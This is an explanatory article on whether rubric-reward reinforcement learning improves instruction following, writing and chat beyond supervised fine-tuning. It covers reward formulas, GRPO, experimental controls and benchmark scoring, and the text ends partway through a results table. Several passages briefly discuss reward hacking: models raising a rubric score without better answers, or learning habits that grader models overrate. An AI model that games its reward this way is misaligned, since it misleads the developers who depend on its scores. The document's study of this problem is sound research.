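# Does reinforcement learning on rubric rewards improve instruction following, writing and chat beyond supervised fine-tuning?

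## What is a rubric reward, and what does "beyond supervised fine-tuning" mean?

Rubric reinforcement learning, or rubric RL, trains large language models with written checklists. For each training prompt, a person or, more often, another language model writes a rubric, which is a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. The model being trained answers the prompt, and a grader checks the answer against each criterion. The share of criteria met is the rubric reward, which training tries to increase.

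Reinforcement learning (RL) has worked best on tasks where a program can check the result, such as arithmetic or code. Few everyday requests can be checked this way. A cover letter or a short story has no single correct answer, and Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, describes rubrics as a way to extend RL to such tasks. A simpler and usually cheaper way to improve a model on them is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce good example answers. Many rubric RL runs start from a model that has already had some SFT. A high score after rubric RL therefore doesn't show how much of that score SFT alone would have achieved.

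### From text predictor to assistant

A base model has had only pretraining, so it has learned to continue text but not yet to answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. It named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms and stopped. Developers call this further training post-training, and they call their own post-trained version of a base model the instruct model.

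SFT is normally the first step. The training data are prompts paired with answers that people or another model wrote, and each update makes the next token (a word or piece of a word) of the example answer a little more likely. The data contain only answers to copy, with no information about which answers to avoid.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is a form of SFT in which a model writes several candidate answers to each prompt, a scorer ranks them, and the model trains on the best. In Lambert's example, four answers to one prompt score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Only the 0.7 answer enters the training set, so the model gets no training signal that the 0.2 answer was bad. Lambert says the usual number of candidates is 10 to 30 or more. When the scorer uses a rubric, the method is called RuFT.

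Distillation means training a model on the outputs or token probabilities of a stronger or better-informed model, the teacher. SFT is also distillation when a stronger model wrote the answers, and so is rejection sampling when the candidates come from stronger models. A gain attributed to SFT may therefore come more from the teacher than from the method.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a way to learn from preferences with a simple classification-style loss and no reinforcement learning. The pairs usually stay fixed during training, so the model gets no feedback on its newer answers.

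In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes answers and a grader scores them. An update shifts the policy towards the higher-scoring answers, and the updated policy writes the next batch. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also distinguishes SFT, which trains on prepared pairs of prompts and responses, from RL, which updates the model from its own generations.

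### How a rubric becomes a number

A rubric for one prompt consists of criteria c₁, c₂ and so on, each with a weight wᵢ for its importance. The training grader, which may be a language model or a program, returns a verdict bᵢ on each criterion: 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it does not. The usual reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

reward = Σ wᵢbᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1 when all weights are positive, so a prompt with twenty criteria has the same maximum reward as a prompt with four.

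Suppose the prompt asks for a story about an unsigned letter, narrated by a lighthouse keeper's daughter, in under 500 words. The rubric has three criteria: the daughter narrates throughout (weight 5), the ending leaves the sender unknown (weight 3), and the story stays under 500 words (weight 2). A program can count the words, but a language model has to judge the other two. If a story meets the first and third criteria but names the sender in its last line, its verdicts are 1, 0 and 1, and its reward is (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. An all-or-nothing reward, which is 1 only when an answer meets every criterion, would be 0.

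Systems weight criteria differently. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses equal weights, so the story would earn two thirds. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) allows negative weights for criteria that describe a fault, and an answer that avoids the fault earns the absolute value of that weight.

A training run can change the share of criteria met and the number of answers that meet every criterion by different amounts. *Autorubric* (2026) used rubric RL on prompts with about seven criteria each. The mean score on 81 validation prompts rose slightly, from 0.756 to 0.795, while the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30. Both gains are probably somewhat inflated, because *Autorubric* used the same 81 prompts to choose which version of the model to keep.

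The story rubric also has no criterion for whether the story is good, so a lifeless story that met all three criteria would earn the full 1.0. For this kind of reason, Mahmoud and colleagues treat the rubric reward as a proxy that allows reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving the quality it stands for.

### How training uses the number

Many rubric RL systems turn rewards into updates with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers and the grader scores them all. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for answers with a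 negative one. A cap limits how far one update can go, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model.

Take four answers to the lighthouse prompt. Their mean reward is 0.5 and their standard deviation about 0.14.

| Answer | Criteria met | Rubric reward | Advantage | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | narrator, length | 0.7 | +1.41 | 0 |
| B | narrator only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
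| C | open ending, length | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| D | open ending only | 0.3 | −1.41 | 0 |

The model moves towards answer A and away from answer D. It learns nothing from B or C, even though B succeeds exactly where C fails. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) object to the weighted sum because it collapses different patterns of verdicts into one number. They replace it with a statistical model of the kind test designers use, which estimates an answer's quality from the whole pattern. Their version scored 1.7 points above ordinary GRPO across four test sets, three of them medical or scientific. This suggests that the flaw is real but had only a modest effect in that experiment.

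The last column shows why partial credit matters. Under the all-or-nothing reward, all four answers score 0, which is also the group mean, so every advantage is 0. (The standard deviation is also 0. Implementations add a small constant to the calculation, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes, which avoids dividing by zero.) Apart from the penalty for drift, the prompt then has no effect on the model. The same happens whenever all four answers earn the same score, whether 0.7 or 1.0. The model therefore learns from a rubric only while its answers get different scores, and it learns nothing more from a rubric it has mastered.

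Advantages are scaled by the spread of rewards within a group, however small that spread is, so rewards of 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.48 would produce the same +1.41 and −1.41. Grader mistakes can therefore have a large effect. If four answers all deserve 0.5 and the grader wrongly credits one of them with the length criterion, that answer gets an advantage of about +1.73, more than answer A earned by being better. Every token in an answer also shares its advantage, so training reinforces the line in answer A that gives away the sender as much as the rest of the story. Training discourages such lines only over many groups, as answers without them score higher.

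### Where the method came from

Training on written criteria predates rubric rewards. *Constitutional AI* (2022) described how to train a harmless assistant from a short list of principles that applied to every prompt, without human labels for harmful answers. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trace the development from those principles to rule-based safety rewards in 2024 and then to rubrics for single prompts. They treat a constitution and a rubric as the same kind of object, except that a rubric's author has seen the prompt.

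*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known form of the prompt-specific version. The paper came out in July 2025 and was presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. Gunjal and colleagues built two sets of about 20,000 prompts, one medical and one scientific. For each prompt, a model stronger than the policy wrote a rubric from a reference answer, with 7.5 criteria on average. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter base model called Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers per prompt. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, and GRPO used the grades to update the policy.

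The main result compares rubric rewards with a baseline in which the grader had no rubric and rated each answer from 1 to 10. The best rubric variant scored up to 31% higher than the baseline on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations scored with physicians' rubrics, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. These are relative gains, not differences in points.

This result needs several qualifications. The best variant showed the grader the whole rubric and asked for a single rating from 1 to 10, instead of using the weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weighted sums easier to inspect but sometimes brittle. The weights seem to have mattered little. In a separate test, rubrics without importance labels led to a score of 38.8%, compared with 37.2% with them. The advantage was also much smaller over a baseline whose grader could consult the reference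 answer. GPT-4o-mini graded responses during training and also judged the HealthBench results, so part of the HealthBench gain may come from a better fit to how GPT-4o-mini grades. This is less of a concern for the multiple-choice result, which is scored against known answers.

All of this evidence comes from medicine and science, and Gunjal and colleagues list dialogue among the areas that still needed testing. The headline result also isn't a comparison with SFT, because both sides used reinforcement learning.

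### Three comparisons that papers run together

The phrase "beyond supervised fine-tuning" can be read in at least three ways, each tested by a different experiment. Results tables often compare the finished model with the base model, but that comparison does not answer the question under any of these readings.

The base model is a poor baseline because it fails for reasons that have little to do with quality. A model that answers a request for a story and then drifts into calendar facts will lose to almost any assistant, however well it can write. A modest amount of SFT fixes most of this. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which SFT remained an indispensable first step because it stabilized the output format before RL began. Measuring gains from the base model attributes this improvement to whichever training stage came last. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues,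 2026) reports a gain of this type on Arena-Hard V2, a chat benchmark on which a judge model compares answers. The base model scored 5.2, and the same model scored 74.4 after both SFT and RL.

These readings can give very different gains for RL. In a made-up example, a base model scores 10, SFT raises the score to 50, and RL after SFT raises it to 60. A second round of SFT, as large as the RL stage, would have raised it to 56 instead. The gain from RL is then 50 points over the base model, 10 points over the SFT model, or 4 points over the model with more SFT.

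A comparison of **RL alone against SFT alone** trains two copies of one base model, each with a single method. The result helps a developer who can use only one of them. It provides little evidence about what RL adds to a model that has already had good SFT, which is how many developers use RL. Gunjal and colleagues ran this sort of comparison on medical prompts. On a held-out part of HealthBench, SFT on expert answers scored 20.4% and rubric RL scored 35.9%. RL in which the grader rated each answer against a reference answer, with no rubric, scored 31.7%, so 11.3 of the 15.5 points between SFT and rubric RL appeared without a rubric. The two arms in such comparisons also tend to differ in more than the method. In this one, the SFT arm had no grader and only one fixed set of answers to copy.

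Developers who use SFT followed by RL naturally compare the final model with the SFT model, since they already have both. This comparison excludes gains from fixing the base model's formatting failures, but it still includes the effect of extra training. The model after RL has had more updates, often more prompts, and many verdicts from a grader that may be much stronger than itself. Some of the gain might have come from spending the same resources on any other sensible training.

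**SFT then RL against SFT then more SFT.** This design starts two branches from the same SFT model. One continues with RL and the other with an equal effort of further SFT, ideally rejection sampling with the same rubrics and grader. Both branches get extra training and the information in the rubrics, so neither of these factors can explain a difference between the results. This is the only one of the three designs that isolates RL, because it tests whether it helps a model to learn from its own fresh answers, including bad ones, rather than from a selection of good ones.

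*DeepSeekMath* has an early example from mathematics, where correct answers exist and no rubric is needed. It continued training one instruction-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters by several methods. Two of these only fine-tuned the model on filtered answers. One used rejection sampling with candidates from the frozen starting model, and the other drew new candidates from the model as it changed. *DeepSeekMath* reports that the two did about equally well early on, but that fresh sampling later did clearly better on both benchmarks. Some of the gains credited to RL may therefore come from fresh samples, so a demanding control would use them in the SFT branch too.

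The split isolates the effect of RL only if the branches match in everything else, and a mismatch can favour either side. Both branches need the same starting model, because SFT models differ in how much they improve with further training. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) even redesigns the SFT stage to prepare the model for RL. Both branches also need the same prompts. If the RL branch uses writing prompts while the SFT branch uses a general mixture, a gap on a writing test reflects the extra training on writing.

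The effect of the teacher model is easier to overlook. Rubrics written by a frontier model carry some of its knowledge into training, much as its answers would, so an SFT branch that copies a weaker model's answers starts at a disadvantage unrelated to the method, which makes RL look better by comparison. The choice of training examples alone can also decide the outcome. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) disputes the common finding that RL carries over to unfamiliar tasks better than SFT does, and argues that plain SFT equals or beats RL on such tasks when its training data are suitable.

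Budget is the hardest condition to meet, because the two methods use different resources. With 16 answers per prompt and 7.5 criteria per rubric, as in the data of Gunjal and colleagues, a grader that checks each criterion separately makes 120 judgments every time the model trains on a prompt. SFT on an existing answer needs none. Two branches that see the same number of prompts can therefore use very different amounts of compute. With the same compute, the SFT branch could train on many more examples or go through several rounds of rejection sampling.

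## How do the benchmarks score instruction following, writing and chat?

Benchmarks for instruction following, writing and chat differ most in who or what scores the answers. On some, a program checks the answer, for instance by counting its words. On others, a judge model goes through a list of criteria, which is also how most rubric rewards work. In chat arenas, a judge model or a person chooses the better of two answers. Even when an RL branch and an SFT branch match in everything else, the gap between their scores depends on the benchmark, and the same model can show a large gain on one and a loss on another.

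### Tests that a program scores

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a short program can check. The 25 types of instruction include a minimum number of sentences, a required keyword and a ban on commas. Zhou and colleagues left out instructions such as "write with a funny tone" because people can disagree about whether an answer complies. To build the prompts, they attached one to three instructions to a simple request, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, and edited the results by hand.

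IFEval has a strict and a loose version of each check. The strict check tests the answer as written. The loose check also tests copies of the answer with the asterisks for bold or italic type, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these removed, and the answer passes if any version passes. If a prompt requires an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks break the match, so the answer fails the strict check but passes the loose one. The loose check can also wrongly pass an answer, such as one that meets a word limit only after its first line is removed.

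The results also depend on whether the score counts instructions or whole prompts. In the original tests, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of instructions under strict scoring, but it followed every instruction in only 76.9% of prompts. Under loose scoring, the figures were 85.4% and 79.3%. The same answers produced four scores that differ by up to 8.5 points, and papers differ in which they report. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports only strict scores, while *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) averages the strict and loose results.

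IFEval's fixed list of 25 constraint types makes it easy to train for. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues argue that most models have overfitted to it, and they built IFBench to test whether models can also follow unfamiliar constraints. IFBench has 300 prompts, although *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) counts 294. It combines real user requests with 58 new kinds of constraint, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of declarative to interrogative sentences. Like IFEval, it has strict and loose scores. In mid-2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench, while some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval.

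Neither benchmark uses a judge model, so a model cannot raise its score by appealing to a judge's taste. A gain is good evidence that the model follows such constraints more often. But the program checks only the constraints. One IFEval prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and sets a word limit, and an answer with the wrong name would pass if it was short enough.

RL can raise a model's instruction-following scores while lowering its chat score. Pyatkin and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had already had SFT and DPO, and trained it further with RL on code-checked constraints. Its score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench, but fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark. Pyatkin and colleagues say models trained this way tend to put the constraint ahead of the task, for example when asked for a tiramisu recipe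 in which no word may appear twice. The reward came from programs, not rubrics, so the experiment doesn't show that rubric RL has the same effect.

### Tests in which a judge model checks criteria

A short program can't check most of what people ask for, so other benchmarks give a judge model a list of criteria for each prompt. He et al. compare several of these benchmarks, including their own, AdvancedIF.

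| Benchmark | Prompts | Who wrote the prompts | Who wrote the criteria | Conversations with several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InFoBench | 500 | people | people | no |
| FollowBench | 1,852 | people and models | models | no |
| MultiChallenge | 273 | people and models | people | yes |
| AdvancedIF | 1,645 | people | people | yes |

FollowBench covers five types of constraint (content, situation, style, format and example) and makes them harder level by level. The model used as the judge can vary from paper to paper. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* uses GPT-4o-mini to judge FollowBench responses. For MultiChallenge, He and colleagues use o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, as the judge and report the average score over all conversations.

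AdvancedIF, a benchmark from Meta, contains 1,645 dialogues. Of these, 402 consist of a single request with at least six instructions, 736 test whether the model still follows instructions from earlier in a conversation, and 507 test whether it follows instructions in the system prompt, the standing text in which a developer tells the model how to behave. Experts wrote each prompt and its rubric of up to 20 criteria. They kept only prompts on which a model's last answer had failed, so AdvancedIF is harder than a random sample of such requests.

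o3-mini judges each criterion separately, and an answer counts only if it meets all of them. The overall score is the plain average of the three category percentages. This gives each of the 402 single-request dialogues more influence than each of the 736 longer conversations.

WritingBench gives partial credit instead. It covers six domains, from creative to legal writing, according to *Writing-RL* (2025). *RARE* (2026) describes the official protocol, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores each answer on five criteria. An answer's score is the average of those five scores, a domain's score is the average of its answers' scores, and the overall score is the average of the domain scores, weighted equally. *RARE* uses 500 of the benchmark's prompts for testing and another 500 for training.

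*Writer-R1* (2026) instead scores WritingBench with the benchmark's own 7-billion-parameter critic model. A critic of that size and a frontier model may well score the same piece of writing differently, so a WritingBench score from one shouldn't be compared with a score from the other.

### How the scoring rule changes the size of a gain

He et al. give an example in which a user asked for five to eight hikes in the Ozarks and the rubric had seven criteria. The answer met six and failed one because its headers were bold but not italic or underlined. With equal weights, its rubric reward would be 6/7, or 0.86. Under AdvancedIF's rule, it scores 0, the same as an answer that met none of the criteria.

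Requiring a response to meet every criterion can make a modest improvement look large. Suppose a model meets each of seven criteria with probability p, independently of the others. It then meets all seven with probability p⁷, which is 48% at p = 0.90 and 70% at p = 0.95. A 5-point gain in the share of criteria met therefore raises the benchmark score by 22 points. The effect reverses for a weak model, where increasing p from 0.50 to 0.55 raises the score only from 0.8% to 1.5%.

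Real failures are unlikely to be independent, and the all-criteria gain depends a lot on how they cluster. If every answer met either all seven criteria or none, the rise from 0.90 to 0.95 would add just 5 points. If no answer missed more than one criterion, the share of perfect answers would rise from 30% to 65%, a gain of 35 points. So readers can't tell from a published all-criteria gain how much the individual criteria improved, unless the paper also gives the share of criteria met.

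In the *Autorubric* run described earlier, the share of perfect answers also rose faster than the share of criteria met. The same effect appears in IFEval but is weaker because each prompt has at most three instructions. In the original tests by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4 led Google's PaLM 2 Small by 28 points on the share of instructions followed and by 34 points on the share of prompts with every instruction followed.

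Rubric length also affects the score. If p = 0.95 and the criteria are independent, a model passes 74% of prompts with six criteria but only 60% of prompts with ten. AdvancedIF's system-prompt dialogues average 9.8 criteria and its longer conversations average 6.1. GPT-5 scored about the same on both, 72.8% and 73.9%, which suggests it met individual criteria more reliably in the system-prompt dialogues.

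### Tests that compare answers

Chat arenas have no checklist for each prompt. They measure how often people or a judge model prefer one model's answers to another's.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Rival answer | Who chooses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard V2, hard prompts | 500 | o3-mini | a judge model | win rate |
| Arena-Hard V2, creative writing | 250 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | a judge model | win rate |
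| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | GPT-4-turbo | a judge model | win rate, plain or length-controlled |
| EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3 | 32, with three answers each | other models' answers | Claude Sonnet | rating, plus a separate rubric score |
| LMArena | whatever users submit | another model's answer | the user | rating |

**Arena-Hard V2** matters most here because the *RubricHub* model's score on it rose from 5.2 to 74.4. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that the test has 500 hard prompts and 250 creative writing prompts, and gives separate results for each set. The hard prompts are demanding user requests, such as open-ended software problems and mathematics questions. In these results, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash score exactly 50.0 with no margin of error, as a baseline must when compared with itself. GPT-4.1 mini also scores 50.0 on creative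 writing, but with a margin of nearly 3 points either way, because its score comes from actual comparisons with the baseline.

The Arena-Hard judge follows fixed instructions, which *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reproduces. It first writes its own answer to the prompt, then compares both models' answers with its own, corrects any mistakes, and considers whether they are helpful, relevant and concise. It then gives one of five verdicts, from a clear win for one answer to a clear win for the other. The judge model can be replaced, and *Behind Aggregate Scores* varied it systematically, so an Arena-Hard score should be reported with the judge's name.

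A paper reporting an Arena-Hard V2 score also needs to state whether it used style control, which adjusts for length and formatting. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* reports style-controlled scores in its main tables and raw scores separately. The name "Arena-Hard V2" doesn't indicate which kind of score a paper used or how to combine the benchmark's two parts. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes the 750 prompts as evenly split between mathematics or coding and creative writing, but the results tables list 500 hard prompts and 250 creative writing prompts. With the 500/250 split, a simple average of the two parts' scores would give each creative writing prompt twice the weight of each hard prompt.

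A win rate of 74.4 means that the judge preferred the model's answers to the baseline's about three times in four, not that three quarters of the answers were good. The same improvement also raises the win rate more when a model starts near the middle of the scale than when it starts near either end. In the Bradley–Terry model, the usual mathematical model of paired comparisons, a given improvement multiplies the odds of winning by a fixed factor. Tripling the odds raises a win rate of 50% to 75%, but it raises 5% to only 14% and 90% to 96%.

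AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a judge to compare the new model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4-turbo's answers, according to *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's tendency to prefer longer answers.

**EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3** tests story writing and produces two scores, a rubric score and a rating. Its 32 prompts cover areas such as humour and romance. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains that each model answers every prompt three times, giving 96 pieces. For the rubric score, the judge reads each piece alone and grades it on criteria such as character development and prose quality. For the rating, the judge compares pieces from different models. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) says these comparisons use nine criteria and include measures to reduce known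 biases towards length, position and incoherent poetic prose. A system like the one used for chess ratings then calculates the rating from wins and their margins.

Using three answers per prompt reduces the effect of chance, but the result still rests on only 32 prompts. The rating also depends on which models are in the pool, as Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* explains for another story-writing test. A model's rating can change when others join, even if its stories stay the same. An EQ-Bench rating is comparable with the public leaderboard only if the calculation includes the leaderboard's stored results. The rubric score doesn't depend on the pool, and *Writing-RL* uses it for its EQ-Bench evaluation. Two papers that both report "EQ-Bench" may therefore be reporting different quantities.

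LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, rates models using human votes. Users submit their own prompts, see answers from two models and choose one. The site also publishes a separate ranking for creative writing. LMSYS (2024), the group that started Chatbot Arena, described the cost of evaluating one model this way as "very high", compared with about $25 for the first version of Arena-Hard.

### Where the test resembles the training reward

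Rubric RL and the criterion-based benchmarks both use a model to grade answers against a checklist. If a model scores higher on such a benchmark after rubric RL, the score alone doesn't show whether its answers have improved or it has learned how grader models read criteria. For instance, it may have learned to make each required element so explicit that no grader could miss it.

*RARE* is an example of close overlap between training and testing. It trains on 500 WritingBench prompts with five starting criteria each and tests on another 500, also with five criteria each. The grader is GPT-4.1-mini in training and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in testing. Changing the grader guards against score gains from habits that only the training grader overrates, but probably not from habits that both overrate.

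AdvancedIF differs more from most rubric training. People wrote its criteria, whereas models write most training rubrics, and it gives no partial credit. IFEval and IFBench keep the checklist but replace the model judge with a program. Arena-Hard V2 and AlpacaEval use a model judge without a checklist for each prompt. A gain on both a code-checked benchmark and a chat arena is therefore harder to attribute to the training format than a gain on WritingBench alone. EQ-Bench is a mixed case because its judge uses general criteria for fiction even when it compares two pieces.

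Similarity between training and test can also be harmless. A criterion-based test measures whether a model meets explicit requirements, so for people who want that, training on the same kind of task is sensible. The concern is greater for writing and chat, where a list of requirements captures less of what readers value.

### How often the judges agree with people

Code-checked benchmarks mostly avoid the question, although a program can still score an answer incorrectly. The difference between IFEval's strict and loose scores roughly shows how often stray formatting or an extra line decides the result. Zhou and colleagues measured a prompt-level difference of 2.4 points for GPT-4 and 3.9 points for PaLM 2 Small.

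Even the better model judges disagree with human experts fairly often about whether a response meets a criterion. He and colleagues measured agreement with experts as an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect judge and falls when a judge wrongly marks a criterion as met or unmet. The AdvancedIF judge, o3-mini, scored 0.723. Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model without special training for the task, scored 0.515, and the version that He and colleagues trained as a grader scored 0.728.

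Because an answer must meet every criterion to pass, the score falls sharply when the judge wrongly fails criteria that the answer met. If a judge did this for 5% of met criteria, a perfect answer to a seven-criterion prompt would pass only 70% of the time. GPT-5 passed 86.9% of the single-request dialogues, so o3-mini must make this mistake less often, at least on GPT-5's answers. Wrongly granted criteria raise the score, and the F1 score doesn't show which error is more common.

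Published agreement figures for chat arenas mostly measure how well a benchmark reproduces people's ranking of models, not how often its judge picks the answer a person would pick. LMSYS compared the rankings of 20 leading models on two benchmarks with the ranking from Chatbot Arena's human votes. Agreement was 89.1% for the first version of Arena-Hard and 81.2% for length-controlled AlpacaEval. These figures date from April 2024, before either of Arena-Hard V2's baseline models existed, so they are weak evidence about the current version.

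Agreement on individual pieces of writing is lower. *LitBench* tested judges on 2,480 pairs of Reddit stories with known human preferences. The best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with people 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Reward models trained on 43,827 other pairs reached 78%.

A judge with 73% agreement can still be useful, because random mistakes shrink a difference without reversing it. Suppose people prefer a new model's stories 60% of the time and the judge picks their favourite 73% of the time, with errors that are independent of which model wrote the story. The judge will then prefer the new model in 0.60 × 0.73 + 0.40 × 0.27 = 54.6% of comparisons, so a 10-point lead over an even split shrinks to 4.6 points. Systematic mistakes are worse because averaging over more prompts doesn't remove them. If the judge tends to err in favour of ornate prose,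 a model that learns to write that way will score higher whether or not readers like it.

Surge AI claims that this happens on EQ-Bench. It reports that the benchmark's scoring agreed with expert writers "as little as 43% of the time", which is worse than guessing. The phrase "as little as" suggests that 43% is the lowest of several results. Surge AI also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because it sells human-written data, provided the prompts and rubrics for AdvancedIF, and runs a rival leaderboard judged by expert writers.

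Its main example used a prompt for a short story about moving from high school to college, in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. One answer, from the model then ranked second on EQ-Bench, had four metaphors in its first five sentences. The expert judges preferred a plainer story by Gemini 3 Flash. The EQ-Bench judge preferred the ornate story overall and on seven of nine criteria, including coherence. It favoured Gemini's only for avoiding verbosity and poetic overload. A single example can't establish how often the EQ-Bench judge and the experts disagree in this way.

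Human votes have weaknesses too. Surge AI argues that LMArena users often spend only a few seconds on a choice, which favours polished formatting and confident prose over coherent stories. If so, a judge model that matched those votes perfectly would reproduce their faults.

### How much room is left at the top

Frontier models already saturate IFEval, according to He et al., and Llama 4 Maverick scored 89.9 on it before they trained the model further. When two methods both finish near 90, the test can hardly show which is better. The small size of a gain may reflect the test's ceiling more than the training.

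IFBench and AdvancedIF left more room for improvement when their developers published the results. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that scored 92.2 on IFEval scored only 44.6 on IFBench. On AdvancedIF, the best scores in late 2025 were 77.9 for GPT-5 and 74.7 for Gemini 3 Pro. Assuming for simplicity that the criteria are independent, a model scoring 77.9 meets about 97% of them, so the remaining failures may be fairly minor. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap to a perfect score since then.

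Strong models also beat Arena-Hard V2's baselines by a wide margin. LLM Stats' *Arena-Hard v2* listed a best reported score of 86.2 in June 2026. That list is evidently incomplete, because *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* reports that OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, scored 86.8 on the hard prompts and 92.4 on creative writing, both with style control. Most rubric RL experiments use much smaller models that start with far lower scores, so they still have room to improve on this test. The strongest models now beat o3-mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash almost routinely, so these wins provide little information about which strong model writes better.

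## What happens when one model is trained with SFT, with rubric RL, and with both?

Li and colleagues trained the same base models with SFT alone, with rubric RL alone, and with SFT followed by rubric RL, then tested every version on instruction following, writing and chat. For the 14-billion-parameter model, adding RL after SFT raised every score, with gains ranging from 3.5 points on creative writing to 39.5 points on Arena-Hard V2. But the RL stage used more prompts than the SFT stage and trained a separate model for each domain, so these gains can't all be credited to RL.

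Li and colleagues are mostly from Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker, with co-authors at three universities. They released the study in January 2026 and published it at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics that July.

### Building 110,000 rubrics

RubricHub, the dataset used in the experiment, contains about 110,000 prompts, each with its own rubric. Medicine and science each make up 27.1% of the prompts, instruction following 20.9%, writing 15.9% and chat about 9%. The chat prompts come from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat, two collections of real conversations with chatbots. Most of the writing prompts come from datasets for training models to write long texts.

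Language models write the rubrics in three steps. First, several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, draft criteria from the prompt, a reference answer and general principles, such as testing only one thing per criterion. Li and colleagues include the reference answer because rubrics written from the prompt alone tend to become generic. A model then merges the drafts, combining two criteria only if they mean exactly the same thing and keeping the higher weight. Finally, a model compares two high-scoring answers and writes stricter criteria that separate the excellent answer from the good one. The writing and medical rubrics average more than 30 criteria.

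The last step is meant to keep the reward useful for strong models, and it seems to work. Qwen3-235B, which is much larger than the models in the experiment, averages only about 0.6 on the finished rubrics. But some of the difficulty comes from requirements the user never stated.

One sample chat prompt asks how many outcomes are possible when a player turns over two of 26 cards, and offers four options. Choosing the correct option, 650, earns 10 of the rubric's 124 points. Writing the multiplication as a displayed equation also earns 10, and using a numbered list with bold headings earns 9. Discussing a different way of counting, whose result isn't among the options, earns another 25. An answer that explained 26 × 25 = 650 in two plain sentences would miss the 44 points for formatting and the other counting method, so its reward could be at most 0.65.

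A sample writing prompt shows the same tendency. The user asks for a rewritten course description with a list of activities and a list of outcomes. The rubric requires exactly seven activities and five outcomes, with bold labels in a fixed order. These requirements carry 39 of the 197 points, although the user did not specify numbers, order or bold type. They seem to come from the last step, which calls for strict criteria that a grader can verify.

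During training, programs check criteria such as word counts, and gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, checks the rest one at a time. Li and colleagues compared several graders with people on 940 criteria using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. A 7-billion-parameter grader scored 0.58, while those with 30 billion or more scored between 0.74 and 0.80. The larger graders' judgments were therefore close to people's, but this comparison doesn't test whether the criteria describe a good answer.

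### Four versions of one model

The experiment starts from Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base, two base models from Alibaba.

For the SFT stage, GPT-5.1 wrote six answers to each prompt in a random sample. Li and colleagues kept the answer with the highest rubric score if it scored above 0.6, which left about 30,000 answers across all domains. They then trained each base model on these answers for three epochs. This method is RuFT, and it is also distillation from GPT-5.1.

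In the RL stage, the model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and each answer received the usual weighted rubric reward. Li and colleagues updated the model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They trained on the full set of prompts, one domain at a time, for up to five passes. They ran this stage once from the base model and once from the SFT model.

These results are for the 14-billion-parameter model. CreateWriting-V3 appears to be the EQ-Bench creative writing test, reported as a rubric score instead of a rating.

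| Benchmark | Base | SFT | RL alone | SFT then RL | Gain from RL after SFT |
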